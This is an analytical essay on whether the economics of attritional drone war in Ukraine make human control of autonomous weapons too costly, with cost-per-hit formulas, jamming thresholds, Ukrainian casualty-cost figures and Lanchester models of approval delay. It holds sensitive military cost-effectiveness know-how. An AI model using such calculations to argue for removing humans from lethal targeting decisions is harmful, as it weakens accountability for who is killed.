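# How cost-exchange pressures in attritional war erode human oversight of autonomous weapons

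## Human control of weapons and the argument that attrition makes it too expensive

Human control of weapons is the requirement that people, rather than machines, decide when and against whom a weapon uses force. For most of history nobody had to write this requirement down, because a rifle or a cannon did nothing until someone fired it. That changed once software could recognise a vehicle in a video and steer an explosive toward it. Since about 2012, governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over how much of the decision a person has to keep. The war in Ukraine, where drones worth a few hundred dollars do much of the fighting, has made cost part of the debate. Some observers argue that a country in a long war cannot afford to put a person in charge of every strike.

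### Attrition, drones and jamming

Attrition means wearing an enemy down through steady losses of people and equipment until it can no longer replace them. Each side tries to destroy more value than it loses. Analysts measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side spends on an engagement divided by what the other side spends or loses in it. A side that spends $5,000 to destroy a $500,000 vehicle has a ratio of 0.01.

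Cost per hit is the more useful figure for comparing two ways of attacking the same kind of target. It is the full cost of a sortie (one flight by one weapon) divided by the probability that the sortie hits a valid target. If a sortie costs $1,000 and hits one time in five, a hit costs $5,000. Destroying a decoy or an ambulance does not count as a hit, because neither is a valid target.

The typical weapon of this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera. One-way attack drones cost as little as $400, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an essay on Ukraine's experience with human oversight, and Ukrainian officials credited drones with more than 80 percent of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. Both sides also fly cheap interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight.

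An FPV pilot depends on the link, the radio, satellite or cable connection between a weapon and its operator. Jamming means transmitting radio noise or false signals to break a link or disrupt satellite navigation. A pilot whose link is jammed loses the video feed, control of the drone or both, and often loses the drone. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on interviews with dozens of officers and manufacturers. By their account, only about 10 to 20 percent of manually flown attacks succeeded, with jamming and unskilled piloting among the reasons.

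### Who chooses the target

Engineers have responded to jamming by moving some of the pilot's work into software on the drone. Much of the public argument about this change is confused because people use "autonomy" to mean two very different things.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon to a target a person has already chosen. The pilot finds a truck in the camera picture and marks it, and the software keeps the weapon on course over the last stretch even if the link to the pilot drops. With machine target selection, software chooses which object or person to attack. Someone may have set the area, the hours and the type of object beforehand, but no person chooses the individual target.

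Terminal guidance and full autonomy look the same from the ground, since in both cases a drone flies its final seconds without a pilot. CSIS found that Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy and that its military calls nearly any unmanned machine "autonomous". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that no international definition exists either, though the US categories are based on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets. In the US scheme, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets an operator has selected, and this category includes "fire and forget" homing missiles, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Terminal guidance therefore counts as semi-autonomous.

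An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, which can make the line hard to draw. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 legal commentary, describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether the operator or the software chose those tanks.

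A second set of terms describes the person's role during an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop an attack. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises attacks. The person's role often depends more on policy than on hardware. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", although its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on every target. An army that requires a person in the loop as a matter of policy can quickly drop the requirement.

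### Meaningful human control

Being in the loop does not guarantee that the person is deciding anything. The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of that worry. The British campaign group Article 36 coined it in a reply to its own government, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). Ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet in a doctrine note of 2011 the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" from an aircraft that reports possible targets to one that fires on them without asking, and had added that this could be lawful. Article 36 answered that a person always sets some parameters of a mission, so the bare promise of "human control" excluded almost nothing. It asked for three things in every individual attack:

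- information: the people responsible know the target area, why this object is a target and what the weapon will do there;
- action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack;
- accountability: those who weighed the information and carried out the attack answer for the result.

Three years later, Article 36 (2016) reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not exercising that control.

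UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that others who borrow the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" tend to drop the last three words. That leaves open whether the control is over weapon systems, their critical functions or attacks. The difference matters because a ministry can test a weapon thoroughly, train its crews and write careful doctrine without anyone looking at the particular attack that kills someone.

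The main rival wording is American and slightly older. Since 2012 the Pentagon has required weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), keeps the phrase. US officials deliberately avoided the word "control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that they thought it too restrictive because it suggests a weapon that depends on constant human input. An American delegation to the UN talks added that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" has plenty of control but exercises hardly any judgment.

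Article 36 and the Pentagon agree about the button but disagree about where human judgment may be exercised. Under the American wording, much of it can be exercised in design, testing and the decision to launch, and the right amount varies with the situation. US diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague for that reason, according to Just Security. The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as a writer in the defence magazine War on the Rocks notes. The text may change, since President Trump ordered a revision by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Other governments have blended the two wordings. A comparison in The Cove, an Australian Army journal, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. The Red Cross still uses the campaigners' phrase, and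 in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued in November, it urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

The stricter standard requires a person to understand, decide on and answer for a use of force, not merely be present. It is more useful for judging an oversight arrangement because an arrangement can fail it.

### Before launch, in flight, after the strike

A person can exercise control at three moments, and jamming does not affect them equally.

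Under advance authorisation, a commander decides before launch what type of target the weapon may attack, where and for how long. This needs no link to the weapon, but the information behind the decision goes out of date. Article 36 (2016) argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer flight always mean less control, because people enter and leave the area and the commander's own aims may change. A commander who approves attacks on one stretch of road for ten minutes has nearly chosen the target, but has almost no say in what is hit if the approval covers a whole district for a day.

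While a weapon is in flight, a person can pick the target, confirm it or call off the attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who decide on an attack to cancel or suspend it in certain circumstances. Jamming removes the person's control, and the weapon then does whatever someone has set it to do when its link is lost. The US directive has a rule on this fallback behaviour.

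After the strike, people can establish what the weapon hit, hold someone responsible and change the next authorisation. This comes too late for the person already hit, but it determines whether a bad setting goes on to cause more deaths. It also depends on records, which are hard to recover from a drone destroyed on impact.

Talk of the "loop" concentrates on the middle moment. The War on the Rocks article argues that the term implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack, and would emphasize human judgment before a weapon is deployed. The objection is partly fair, since nobody can recall an artillery shell. But a shell does not search for a target, so a judgment made before firing still covers what it hits, whereas when a machine selects the target, the earlier judgment covers only a category of targets.

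### The erosion argument

The claim that attrition will wear away human control runs as follows.

1. Attrition rewards the cheapest hit. Military planners already think in these terms. The mission of the new US Autonomous Warfare Command includes "winning the cost exchange", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.
2. Jamming makes the link costly or useless. An army must either pay to protect the connection or lose most of the drones that rely on it.
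3. Operators are scarce, and the enemy hunts them. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian frontline units stand at 50 to 60 percent of authorised strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week.
4. The enemy faces the same incentives. A Russian diplomat told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations put human control first and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", a remark that appears in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*; Ukrainian intelligence has since described a Russian drone that reportedly selects its own targets.
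5. So each side gives up control, because the one that keeps it pays more for every hit and loses.

In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". The Cipher Brief describes a less obvious loss of control, in which human approval is still formally required but the conditions for exercising it no longer exist. Ukraine's Avengers software can flag up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or more than one a minute around the clock. People still validate the targets, but tired people under that load tend to accept what a machine proposes, which psychologists call automation bias.

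Evidence supports the first three premises, although the 70 percent figure comes from one brigade's worst week and is not a rate for the whole army. These premises show that human control costs money. The conclusion also requires that the cost be too high and that there be no cheaper way to keep control, and they establish neither. The fourth premise is also weaker than it seems, because an enemy that drops human control does not make anyone else's control more expensive. The enemy's choice matters only if it then destroys more for the same money, which would leave the other side with less to spend and more to replace.

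### The case on the other side

Sceptics of the erosion argument can accept that human control has a cost and still deny that anyone has to give it up. They have three replies, some stronger than others.

There are cheaper ways to maintain the link between a weapon and its operator. A cable, for instance, carries no radio signal for an enemy to jam. How far such methods reach and what they cost are empirical questions.

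The evidence is mixed on whether people still recognise targets better than software does, and so on whether removing them wastes weapons and kills the wrong people. CSIS interviewees said that software struggled with fast-moving and camouflaged targets, but also that it could identify decoys that fool the human eye. Software has improved since those interviews. But recognising a tank is easier than noticing that its crew is trying to surrender, and being better at the first does not make software better at the second.

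The strongest reply to the cost argument is that most of the gain from autonomy comes from guidance, which leaves the choice of target with a person. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch, raised the success rate from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. People still made every decision to engage. Taking the middle of each range, an army needs about 6.7 sorties per hit without guidance and about 1.3 with it, while a perfect weapon would need one. Machine target selection can therefore add very little accuracy against targets a pilot has already found. Any other benefit has to come from saving operators' time, or from flights on which no link works long enough for anyone to choose a target.

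These figures should be treated with caution because several of the people CSIS interviewed make such systems, and "success" meant landing within a reasonable radius rather than striking a precise point. In 2024, only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones were on order, while nearly two million drones were built. Still, later practice is consistent with the trend the figures suggest. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes target recognition and navigation assistance as already routine in Ukraine, and The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy is still rare.

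### What "economically untenable" means

People on both sides of the debate use words like "unaffordable" loosely, often to mean only "more expensive than the alternative". Settling the claim with evidence requires a threshold. Human control is economically untenable when keeping it costs more per hit than a military can pay and still hold its position.

Suppose a side can spend B on strikes in a month and needs N hits on valid targets in that month to hold its ground. The most it can pay per hit is B/N. With $10 million and a need for 5,000 hits, the ceiling is $2,000. If a hit costs $800 when software chooses the target and $1,500 when a person does, control nearly doubles the price and is still tenable. At $2,500 it is not. (The numbers are invented.)

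The ceiling on what an army can afford falls when the enemy attacks with more vehicles and men, and rises when an ally sends money. An army can also have funds for a million drones but too few pilots to fly them, so the test has to be applied to operators as well as dollars. It should use the cost of the cheapest arrangement that meets the standard of meaningful human control, which may be very different from one pilot flying one drone by radio. Because the test covers only affordability, a finding that human control is unaffordable would not make it lawful to drop it.

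The first step in applying the test is to compare the cost of a hit with and without a human choosing the target. The next is to examine how operator losses affect a long war and when supervision becomes a formality. The test then covers how to keep a link under jamming, air defence as a separate case, fallback behaviour and the cost of errors. The last steps are to choose an oversight design that works with little time and no link, and to consider whether its limits hold once the enemy has dropped its own.

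## Calculate what a hit costs with and without a human choosing the target

An army can lower its cost per hit by making sorties cheaper or by making more of them succeed. With p standing for the probability that a sortie hits a valid target:

cost per hit = (drone + added electronics + operator) / p

The drone's price includes its explosive charge. Added electronics are anything the basic model lacks, such as a guidance module. The operator's share covers the crew's pay, training and risk for the time one sortie takes, and is the hardest of the three to price.

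### Where sorties fail

For a sortie to succeed, the drone has to arrive near the target, keep its link for as long as it needs one, strike the target and have an effect when it does. Each step has its own probability, counted only among drones that got through the steps before it, and p is the product:

p = arriving × keeping the link × striking × having an effect

Because the success rates of the steps multiply, one weak step makes each hit more expensive. Four steps that each work 90 percent of the time give a hit rate of 66 percent. If one of them drops to 30 percent, the hit rate falls to 22 percent and the cost of a hit triples.

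Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who served on an FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025, gives an unusually detailed breakdown of sortie results in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. The article counts a sortie as a hit only if the drone reached the intended target and its charge exploded, and 43 percent met that standard. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. Unannounced jamming by the team's own side accounted for about 3 percent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 percent. In about 10 percent of sorties, the drone struck the target but failed to explode.

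Out of 100 sorties, roughly 63 kept their link, 53 struck the target and 43 had an effect. About ten kept their link but flew into trees or power lines, ran out of battery or missed. This team lost more drones to broken links than to all other failures combined. The probability of keeping the link is 0.63. A drone that keeps its link has a 0.84 probability of reaching and striking the target, and a strike has a 0.81 probability of an effect.

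The same team's success rate drops to between 20 and 30 percent if the count includes missions it declined because of weather, faults or known jamming. A declined mission uses up no drone, so 43 percent is the right rate for calculating the cost of a hit. The lower rate measures how often a commander's request for a strike will produce one. Jajcay also found that about a quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them from taking off. This raises the price of a working drone by up to a third, depending on how much the crew can repair or strip for parts.

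Long-range drones fail at a different step, on the way to the target. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises interviews with Ukrainian officers by RUSI, a London defence think tank. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended site, about 10 arrive. Each drone costs $20,000 to $80,000, so Ukraine spends between $200,000 and $1.2 million for each one that arrives.

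### When extra equipment pays for itself

Suppose a sortie costs c and hits with probability p. An add-on costing m raises the hit rate to q. It lowers the cost per hit if

(c + m) / q < c / p

which rearranges to

m / c < q / p − 1

In words, the add-on pays if it raises the hit rate by a larger percentage than it raises the cost of the sortie.

Terminal guidance easily passes this test. One Ukrainian manufacturer told CSIS that its guidance module costs $50 to $100. A $100 module adds a seventh to the cost of a $700 sortie, so a hit rate of 20 percent has to rise only to 23 percent to break even. CSIS's interviewees reported a far larger rise, to 70–80 percent. The study is slightly inconsistent about the size of the gain. It describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, but its ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The module would still be worth buying even if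 manufacturers had exaggerated the benefit many times over.

The same rule applies to training. Operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, skilled pilots hit 3.2 times as often, so an army could spend up to 2.2 times the original cost of each sortie on top of that cost to gain their skill without raising the cost per hit. Matlack and Gill (2026), in a study of Ukrainian drone training for the London School of Economics, cite an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 percent of a mission's success. Guidance software partly replaces that skill and helps novices far more than experts. CSIS found that soldiers learn to use it in a day or less, whereas Jajcay reports that the basic piloting course takes five weeks and real proficiency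 takes months.

A drone that costs twice as much as another is the better buy if it hits more than twice as often. The Economist's *How cheap drones are transforming warfare in Ukraine* (2024) reported research by Jack Watling and colleagues at RUSI, who argued that an FPV drone needs night sensors, a better radio and a heavier charge to have a good chance of destroying an armoured vehicle. Those features raise the price of a drone, and there was an early worry that drones would not stay cheap.

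### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. They compare three ways of attacking the same kind of target with the same $500 drone.

| Who chooses and who steers | Cost of a sortie | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot chooses the target and steers by radio to the end | $500 + $200 operator = $700 | 0.20 | $3,500 |
| A person chooses the target and terminal guidance steers | $500 + $100 electronics + $200 operator = $800 | 0.50 | $1,600 |
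| Software chooses the target and steers | $500 + $300 electronics + $20 operator = $820 | 0.45 | about $1,820 |

The price of the drone is realistic. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost* gives about $400 for an FPV drone, and Jajcay gives about $500 in materiel for a sortie. The price of the guidance module is at the top of the manufacturer's range. The example's hit rate of 0.2 for ordinary manual attacks is the best that CSIS reports, and its rate of 0.5 for guided attacks is well below what CSIS reports, so the example understates the benefit of guidance. With a $400 drone, a $75 module and the middle of the CSIS ranges, a hit costs $4,000 by radio and $900 with guidance.

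The $200 for the operator and most of the last row have no such backing. The Ukrainian data do not give a separate hit rate for targets that software chose, so the example assumes that software steers as well as in the second row but picks an invalid target, such as a decoy, one time in ten. This lowers 0.50 to 0.45.

Moving from manual flight to terminal guidance saves $1,900 per hit, and a person still chooses the target. Removing the person as well adds about $220 to the cost. The first result would survive almost any reasonable change in the inputs. The second would not:

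- If the electronics for machine selection cost less than $200 instead of $300, software becomes the cheaper chooser. That is quite possible, since the manufacturer that spoke to CSIS was already testing target recognition on very inexpensive hardware.
- If an operator costs more than about $325 per sortie, and machine selection still needs a tenth of the operator's time, software again becomes cheaper.
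- If software reaches a hit rate on valid targets above 0.51, slightly better than the person's, it also wins.

The estimate of the operator's cost deserves the most suspicion, because a soldier's pay is a poor guide to it in an army that cannot find enough soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that some Ukrainian units are down to 30 percent of their authorised strength and that in places a dozen fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. An hour of a pilot's time is then worth whatever the pilot could otherwise have achieved, which may be several times the wage.

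Software that chooses the wrong target also does damage that the table omits. The table counts a strike on an ambulance only as a failed sortie costing $820 and leaves out the harm to the people inside.

### When jamming starts before the choice

If jamming starts before a person has marked a target, terminal guidance has nothing to follow. Suppose the hit rate of the second arrangement then falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A hit would cost $800 / 0.1 = $8,000, more than four times the cost with machine selection, assuming the onboard software works as well as before.

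Machine selection becomes cheaper once the hit rate for human-chosen targets drops below 800 / 1,822, or about 0.44. Guidance with a good link achieves 0.5, so it does not take much jamming to cross this threshold. If a share j of sorties lose the link before anyone has chosen a target, the average hit rate is 0.5 − 0.4j, which falls to 0.44 when j is about 15 percent.

Human choice may still be affordable at that point. Its cost stays under the invented ceiling of $2,000 per hit until a quarter of sorties lose the link too early, which brings the hit rate down to 0.40. If between 15 and 25 percent of sorties lose the link too early, an army would save money by letting software choose, but it could hold its position without doing so. The army could also improve the link, for example with a fibre-optic cable. If that restored the hit rate to 0.5, the army could pay about $110 more per sortie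 before machine selection became cheaper.

The argument therefore depends more on how often jamming breaks the link before the pilot can choose a target than on how often jamming occurs at all. Jajcay's 31 percent figure does not separate jamming before that point from jamming after it. CSIS describes Russian jammers that protect a single position or vehicle out to a few hundred metres, and others that cover much larger areas. Targeting software can typically recognise and lock on to a target from about a kilometre away, so a pilot can choose the target before the drone comes within range of a small jammer, and the drone can continue without the link. Large jammers can break the link before the pilot sees anything. If small jammers caused most of the losses on Jajcay's front, terminal guidance would have prevented many of them and human choice would have remained the cheaper option. The claim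 that jamming has made human choice too expensive therefore needs evidence of which kind of jamming caused the losses.

### What Ukraine's own numbers show

The largest data set belongs to the Unmanned Systems Forces, the separate branch of Ukraine's military for drones. In June 2026 its commander, Robert Brovdi, claimed that over twelve months the branch had carried out 1.7 million combat sorties, hit 360,000 targets and killed or wounded 102,000 Russian soldiers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians* (2026). That is 21 targets hit per 100 sorties. The rate was almost the same earlier in the period, at 168,000 targets in 832,000 sorties, according to the branch's figures in Espreso's *Ukrainian drone units strike $20 billion worth of Russian military assets* (2026).

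The 21 percent is not a reliable hit rate, even though it matches the 0.2 in the example. Figures from the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, give a much higher ratio. The Public's *Ukrainian drones have changed the course of the war* reports that Ukrainian drone forces were flying over 11,000 combat sorties a day and struck over 150,000 verified targets in March 2026, or about 44 per 100 sorties. The ratios probably differ because the two offices count different things. A reconnaissance flight may or may not count as a combat sortie, and a reusable drone that drops several munitions can hit more than one target in a flight. Neither ratio can replace a count like Jajcay's, which follows individual attacks by one type of drone.

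Officials have also published what it costs to kill or wound a Russian soldier. In March 2026 Brovdi told The Economist that the figure was $878 in materiel (Mazurenko, 2026, *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says*). The branch later estimated about $882 per confirmed strike on enemy personnel, according to UNITED24 Media. In June, Brovdi's data put the average over the past year at $918, but Reuters could not verify that figure (*Exclusive-Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia*, 2026).

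The essay *Scaling to autonomous war drones* gives an estimate of about $1,650 per hit for 2024 but does not say who calculated it, so the apparent fall of almost half since then is weak evidence that drone attacks are getting cheaper. The 2026 figures, which do have a known source, rose slightly between March and June. The essay also suggests that full autonomy might bring the cost down to between $100 and $250, though probably not for long. Under the formula, even a drone that never misses needs one sortie per hit, so a $400 drone that destroys itself costs at least $400 per hit. Reaching $250 would require much cheaper drones or ones that come back.

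The $918 is described as the cost of killing a soldier, but it is almost certainly the cost per casualty, dead or wounded. Reuters reports that the branch "killed" 50,900 soldiers in the first five months of 2026, and Espreso reports 50,238 personnel casualties for the preceding seven months. Together these come to about 101,000, close to Brovdi's total for killed and wounded combined. The Ukrainian outlet razomua.media splits the year's casualties into 53,477 killed and 46,605 wounded, which would put the materiel cost per death at about $1,700.

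### What the price of a casualty leaves out

At $400 each, $918 buys a little over two FPV drones. But the branch flies nearly five sorties for every target it hits, and five single-use drones would cost $2,000, excluding pilots' pay. The figures are consistent if many of the sorties are reconnaissance flights or attacks by reusable drones, whose munitions cost less than $100 each, according to Jajcay. In that case, the $918 is an average over very different weapons and a poor estimate of the cost of a hit with an FPV drone.

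Two estimates based on the budgets of whole units put the cost per kill at more than ten times the cost of materiel alone. In 2024 a drone commander in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade calculated that $100 million would keep a unit in the field for a year and pay for 5,000 lethal strikes. Business Insider's *Ukraine gives the US a sweet deal with one dead Russian soldier* (2024), drawing on a report in The Atlantic, puts this at $20,000 per kill. The Drone Line, a government programme, received $880 million and fielded more than 1,000 crews. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $880M Drone Line has turned Russian movement on frontline* credits it with killing 30,000 Russian soldiers in one winter, or about $29,000 per kill. That figure is too high because the money covered a full year and also paid for attacks on vehicles and other targets.

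Part of the difference is reconnaissance. An FPV pilot usually sees little until the last moments and relies on a navigator who watches the target through other drones. Those drones cost money and get shot down, but the price of the attack does not include their loss.

The cost of losing crews is also missing. Brovdi claims that the branch kills or wounds 400 Russians for every Ukrainian it loses, and DroneXL (2026) gives a cumulative casualty rate of 1 percent for Brovdi's unit. If the 400-to-1 ratio is right, every $100,000 that it costs to lose and replace a crew member adds $250 to the cost of each Russian casualty. A ratio of 50 to 1 would add $2,000. Even in the most successful unit, Brovdi's former brigade, 79 members have died since 2022, according to *Casualties of the Madyar Birds brigade*, a Censor.NET report. Crew losses may also be becoming more frequent. Forces News reports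 that RUSI's Justin Bronk has warned that Russia is hunting the places where operators hide and killing more operators.

The hit counts come from people with a reason to report success. Ukrainian units film their strikes and earn points for confirmed hits. They can exchange these points for equipment. In the autumn of 2025, officials doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier, and hitting an enemy drone pilot now earns twice as many points as hitting an infantryman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Video makes it harder to invent a hit, but units can still interpret unclear footage in their own favor. They also have little reason to document failed sorties carefully, because those earn no points.

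Finally, several weapons often hit the same target. Jajcay found that the vast majority of the team's sorties went against targets that a mortar or another drone had already struck. Comparing only the last drone's cost with the whole result makes the drone look cheap, and if each unit logs its own hit, one destroyed vehicle can be counted two or three times. Jajcay's stricter measure counted only precision strikes that no other available weapon could have made. Fewer than one sortie in ten achieved such a strike, so at $500 per sortie, each one cost more than $5,000.

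Jajcay concludes that mortars usually do the job for less, at under $100 a shell, but this compares the price per shot rather than per hit. By the team's figures, an FPV hit cost about $1,160 in materiel, so a mortar is cheaper only if it needs fewer than about twelve shells per hit. It may well need fewer than that against a stationary position but more against a moving truck.

The opposite comparison has the same weakness. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile buys more than 130 FPV drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the drones have 13 times the effect for the same money. The calculation favours the missile by assuming that it always hits, but it also assumes that a drone hit damages a tank as much as a missile hit does, and it leaves out the time a crew needs to fly 130 sorties.

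### Why a favourable exchange ratio does not win a war

The omissions make drones look cheaper than they are, but even a complete and honest cost-exchange ratio would leave out two quantities that decide a war of attrition. One is how many attacks an army can make. The other is how fast the enemy replaces what it loses. In a simple form:

monthly change in enemy equipment = replacements − (sorties × p × value of a hit)

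Suppose an army flies 1,000 sorties a month at $1,000 each, and 200 of them destroy $10,000 worth of equipment apiece. It spends $1 million to destroy $2 million, a ratio of 0.5. An enemy that replaces $3 million worth each month still grows stronger. The army needs 1,500 sorties a month to stop that growth, and a better ratio helps only if it leads to more hits.

Two Ukrainian statements from 2026 about whether Russia is replacing its losses are hard to reconcile, and both come from the side that counts those losses. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in March that Ukraine was eliminating as many Russian soldiers each month as Russia conscripted, but that the Russian force in Ukraine was still growing, according to NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews*. Brovdi said in May that Russian losses had exceeded reinforcements for five months in a row. Rushton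 (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, reported that by late October the Defence Ministry's total for the year was 302,000 Russians killed or wounded by drones.

At Brovdi's price, all those casualties would have cost about $277 million. Ukraine's 2025 state budget allocated some $18.5 billion to domestically made drones, according to OSW (2025), a Warsaw research institute. Much of that money goes to other tasks, such as reconnaissance and long-range strikes. But if each additional casualty really cost only $918, Ukraine could have paid for many times more, so something other than money must have limited the number.

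Drones were in short supply at the front. OSW estimated in 2025 that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed around 2,500. National production has since risen, and Matlack and Gill expect seven million drones of all types in 2026. Yet Brovdi told the Associated Press, in an interview published by PBS, that the forces attacking Russian supply lines in Crimea had only 14 percent of the equipment they needed for a full campaign. Expensive weapons run short sooner. According to Just Security, Ukraine fired about 700 Patriot interceptors in four winter months, more than the roughly 600 of the most advanced type that the manufacturer had built in a year.

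The value of what a hit destroys is also uncertain. The Unmanned Systems Forces valued the targets they struck in their first year at $40 billion. They have not explained how they calculated this, and razomua.media cites analysts who think the figure uses the prices of new Western equivalents. Losing a worn Soviet-era vehicle costs Russia far less than the price of a new Western one. If the true value were a quarter of the official figure, the cost-exchange ratio would be four times worse.

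The enemy also adapts. Russia's drone force grew from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by May, by Brovdi's count in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*. And some goals cannot be achieved by strikes alone, whatever each hit costs. Military analysts told Reuters that Ukrainian strikes on supply lines had helped nearly halt the Russian advance in May, but Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment said pushing Russian forces back would still take a coordinated ground offensive.

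These shortages change which arrangement is best. An army with plenty of money but too few drones should want the most hits per drone, which in the worked example favours human choice with terminal guidance (0.50 hits per drone, against 0.45 for machine selection). If pilots are scarce instead, the army should want the most hits per hour of a pilot's time. Assuming the operator costs of $200 for human choice and $20 for machine selection reflect the time each takes, machine selection produces nine times as many hits from the same crews, although each hit costs more.

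## Put the operator into a model of attrition

Cost per hit treats every attack separately and ignores time. In battle both sides attack at once, and a side that attacks slowly loses weapons it has not yet used. Estimating the losses caused by slow approval requires equations that relate each side's losses to the other side's fire. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, and M. Osipov, writing in Russia, derived such equations independently during the First World War. Analysts still use them and have applied them to the war in Ukraine, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes.

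### Lanchester's two laws

Let A and B be the number of weapons each side has left. One of A's weapons destroys α of B's weapons per day, and one of B's destroys β of A's. If every weapon aims at a particular target and always has one in reach, the two forces shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

The rate of change of αA² is 2αA × dA/dt, which equals −2αβAB, and βB² changes at the same rate. The difference αA² − βB² therefore stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, A still has weapons when B has none. The sides are evenly matched when αA² = βB².

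This is the square law. A side with half as many weapons needs weapons four times as effective to break even, because extra weapons both add fire and spread the enemy's fire over more targets. If 100 weapons fight 50 of equal quality, the larger side has about 87 left when the smaller side has none.

The linear law describes fire at an area, such as shells landing in a wood where the gunners know the enemy is hiding but cannot see anyone. The more targets the wood contains, the more likely a shell is to hit one, so losses depend on the number of shooters and also on the number of targets:

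dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

Here αA − βB stays constant. Twice the numbers now make up for only half the effectiveness, and 100 against 50 leaves 50.

### The penalty for waiting

Suppose a person must approve each of A's attacks, and at any moment only a fraction f of A's weapons can act, because operators are few or approval takes time. B has no such rule. A's losses follow the same equation as before, since B can hit a waiting weapon as easily as an active one. B's losses fall to fαA under the square law and fαAB under the linear law. The constant quantities become fαA² − βB² and fαA − βB. At equal quality, A breaks even with

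A = B/√f (square law)

A = B/f (linear law)

| Share of A's weapons that can act | Weapons A needs per enemy weapon, square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 10 |

In both laws, f appears only as a multiplier of α. A weapon that spends half its time waiting for approval is therefore as effective as one that never waits but hits half as often, so greater accuracy can offset delay. In the worked cost example, drones hit a valid target 50 percent of the time when a person chose it and 45 percent when software did. At those rates, drones with human-chosen targets destroy more as long as f stays above 0.9.

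That threshold is demanding, but how demanding depends on how long an attack takes. If an attack takes time T and approval adds a wait w, then f = T/(T + w). A two-minute wait gives f = 0.9 for an 18-minute sortie, while a ten-second wait gives f = 0.5 for a ten-second engagement. If a commander can approve the target while the drone is still flying towards it, approval adds no wait.

### When operators are the bottleneck

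A fixed fraction is a generous assumption, because it means that an army that doubles its drones also doubles its operators. Armies can usually buy drones faster than they can train pilots. Suppose instead that A has N operators, each supervising s weapons at a time (the span of control). No more than sN weapons can act at once. As long as A has more weapons than that, aimed fire gives

dB/dt = −αsN

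The number of A's weapons no longer appears in the equation, so B loses the same amount every day however many drones A has in store.

Suppose side A has 50 operators, each supervising one drone, and side B has 100 weapons of equal quality. Each active weapon destroys one enemy weapon every ten days. B then loses five weapons a day and lasts 20 days, while A loses 100 drones. These results are the same whether A starts with 200 drones or 400, because A never needs the extra 200. If each operator could supervise two drones, B would last ten days and A would lose only 50.

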